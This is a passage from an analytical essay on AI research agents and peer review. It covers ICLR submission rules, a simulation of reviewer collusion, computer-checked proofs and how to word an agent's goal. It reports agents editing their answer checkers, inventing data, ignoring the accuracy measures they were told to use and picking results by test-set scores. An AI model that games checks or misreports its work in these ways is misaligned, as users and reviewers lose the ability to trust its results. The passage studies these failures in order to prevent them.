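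The chairs also give evidence for the stricter limit. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author with the publications needed to review. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Yet many were excellent, and the limit applies regardless of quality. If an author exceeds it, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random.

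The limits didn't stop the surge, though there might have been even more submissions without them. Hiemstra (2026) reports on social media that ICLR 2027 received about 60,000 submissions, an unofficial figure that would be roughly three times the 19,525 valid submissions of 2026. At the 2026 rate of 3.9 reviews per submission, 60,000 papers would need about 234,000 reviews.

To find reviewers, ICLR requires anyone with three or more papers to review at least six. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 for 2026. More reviewers mean less work for each, which in the model makes careful reviewing more attractive. But newcomers may miss common mistakes in experiments, and people who review only because they have to may rush.

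ICLR's chairs acknowledge that the submission limits also give established researchers a reason to sell or give away their names, because an unpublished author can submit a second paper by adding a qualified co-author. The chairs ask people to report such offers.

When reviewers compete with the authors they judge, rules about who may submit and review can make dishonest scores more rewarding. Li and colleagues tested this in a simulated conference that included sabotage by rings of reviewers. The participants were simple programs that tried to maximise their own acceptances. Reviewers used 61% of their chances to sabotage a rival when an author's submission limit rose with its past scores, and 10% when the limit was fixed. Under rules like ICLR's, authors who started out qualified to review had 0.316 papers accepted per round, compared with 0.287 for the rest. When reviewers were honest,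 the figures were almost equal, at 0.285 and 0.282.

Letting reviewers bid for papers mattered far more. In a pool of 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got only 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion when the conference assigned reviewers at random. When the conference granted 30% of the ring's bids to review one another, that share rose to 71.0%. If an author has *m* allies and the conference grants each ally's bid with probability *π*, the chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at least

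1 − (1 − *π*)^*m*

If 19 allies bid on a paper and each bid has a *π* = 10% chance of being granted, the chance that at least one is granted is 86%, however large the conference. To keep that chance below 10%, the conference could grant only about one such bid in 180. It usually can't tell which bids come from allies, so it would have to restrict everyone's bids, and some papers would go to reviewers who know less about the subject.

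ICLR also puts authors' reputations at stake. It publishes rejected papers with their authors' names once decisions are out, and reveals who wrote a withdrawn paper immediately. Twenty public rejections would embarrass a person. An agent will care about them only if it cares about its user's reputation, but they may well lead the user to supervise it more closely.

### When a direct check replaces reputation

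The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, takes exponentially more time as the number of unknowns grows. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

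When a program can check a proof, the author's standing doesn't matter, because a famous laboratory's proof has to pass the same test as a stranger's. A sceptic can run the checker too. The agent can't improve its chances by writing a better abstract or finding a kinder reviewer. But the agent must not be able to change the checker, since models have learned to edit the files that check their answers.

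People still need to read the statement that a computer-checked proof establishes. If the formal version of the hypothesis differed subtly from the one researchers care about, the proof would still pass the check. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

The checker also can't establish that a theorem is important. An agent told to become a recognised mathematician could produce thousands of correct theorems that nobody wants. ICLR's chairs treat correctness as mostly objective and significance as a separate, entirely subjective question. They also complain that AI systems seem to have poor taste in research questions even when their work is correct.

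Researchers had already agreed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was important, because many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it was true. A well-known open problem works rather like a registered report, in that the community judges the question before anyone has an answer. A user who wants an agent's work to earn recognition could reasonably pick such a problem. Understanding the answer may still take longer. Fortnow reports that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which made the result easier to learn from.

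A check this complete is rarely possible for experiments, but a partial one often is. To test the claim that a training method needs half the usual data, a conference could run the code on a sixth dataset that the authors have never seen. One success wouldn't prove that the method works everywhere, but an agent that had hidden two failures could well be exposed. The conference would have to pay for the computing and keep the data secret, so it could probably do this only for a few prominent claims.

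### Wording the goal

Users can't reform a conference, but they can choose what to ask of their agents. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper worthy of publication, and their agents did no significant reward hacking. That is encouraging, but they didn't compare these agents with others told to get a paper accepted, so the wording may have made no difference. A direct test would give agents the same question and budget under both wordings and count how often they hid unfavourable results.

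Asking an agent for a paper that deserves recognition should help in principle, because the agent can then admit that a paper isn't good enough without automatically failing the task. But the agent can easily end up pursuing a number elsewhere in the instructions instead, as agents in the AI Village did with the upload cap when they were asked for good videos.

Luo and colleagues found a similar effect in a controlled experiment. They had research systems choose four of 20 benchmarks that varied in difficulty. When the list gave no published scores, the AI Scientist-v2 chose about evenly across difficulty levels. When the list included the best known score for each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones, the system strongly favoured the easy ones. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list either way. A user who knows which tests matter should therefore name them instead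 of leaving the choice to the agent.

Telling an agent which methods are forbidden is an obvious precaution, but the evidence that it works is indirect. Training on popularity partly overrode El and Zou's instruction to stay faithful to the facts. Luo and colleagues told both systems which two measures of accuracy to use, but in a substantial share of runs the AI Scientist-v2 ignored both and reported something else. Prohibitions probably work best when someone can check whether they were followed, and "report the results on all five datasets" is easier to check than "be honest". No list will be complete, though, because someone who sets an agent to fix bugs is unlikely to think of forbidding attacks on a volunteer's character.

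It also helps to keep the grader separate from the agent, as Kirgis and colleagues did by having the researchers behind each question grade the papers. Luo and colleagues tested two systems that lack this separation. Both use a language model to choose which experiment to report, and that model sees the results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to save for a final check. The team gave each system five candidates and reversed their ranking on the test data, leaving all the earlier results unchanged. Agent Laboratory then picked the candidate with the best earlier results 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist-v2 picked the one with the worst nearly half the time. Hiding the test results until the system has chosen would keep them from influencing the choice, though the team didn't test this.

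An agent can get advice without also getting a score to optimize. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, for example, gives authors private comments that reviewers never see. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 31% of responding ICML authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of the comments. Of those with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer the survey. The separation between advice and evaluation would weaken if reviewers relied on a similar model, because authors who followed the tool's advice would then be tailoring their papers to the review.

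Finally, a user can count an honest report of failure as a success. Researchers have tested only part of this idea. When Yang and colleagues removed the pressure to finish, agents were more candid about inventing data but still did it. Researchers don't know whether rewarding agents for reporting failure would do more.

A reward for honestly reporting failure has to be large enough to compete with gaming but small enough that the agent still tries to succeed. Suppose an agent's project has failed, and gaming the judges would give it a 50% chance of recognition worth 1 and a 20% chance of getting caught and losing 1. Gaming is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so an honest report of failure has to earn more than 0.3. But if the agent can collect a reward *r* without trying, and an honest attempt has a 30% chance of success, the attempt adds only 0.3 × (1 − *r*) to its expected payoff. With *r* =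 0.4, the attempt adds 0.18, compared with 0.3 if there were no reward, and an agent that finds the work demanding may give up at once.

A user can reduce this problem by rewarding failures only when the agent has tested them properly. The instructions for the training method might read as follows.

*Find out whether this method really needs only half the data. Test it on the five datasets listed and report every result. If you repeat a run, report the average. Someone else will test the final version on data you haven't seen. If the method fails, a report with logs showing that you tested it thoroughly counts as success.*

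These instructions don't mention acceptance, so the user still has to decide whether and where to submit the paper. They also require more than a list of failed attempts. The agent that rejected its ideas for an alarm after hasty tests would probably not have met them.
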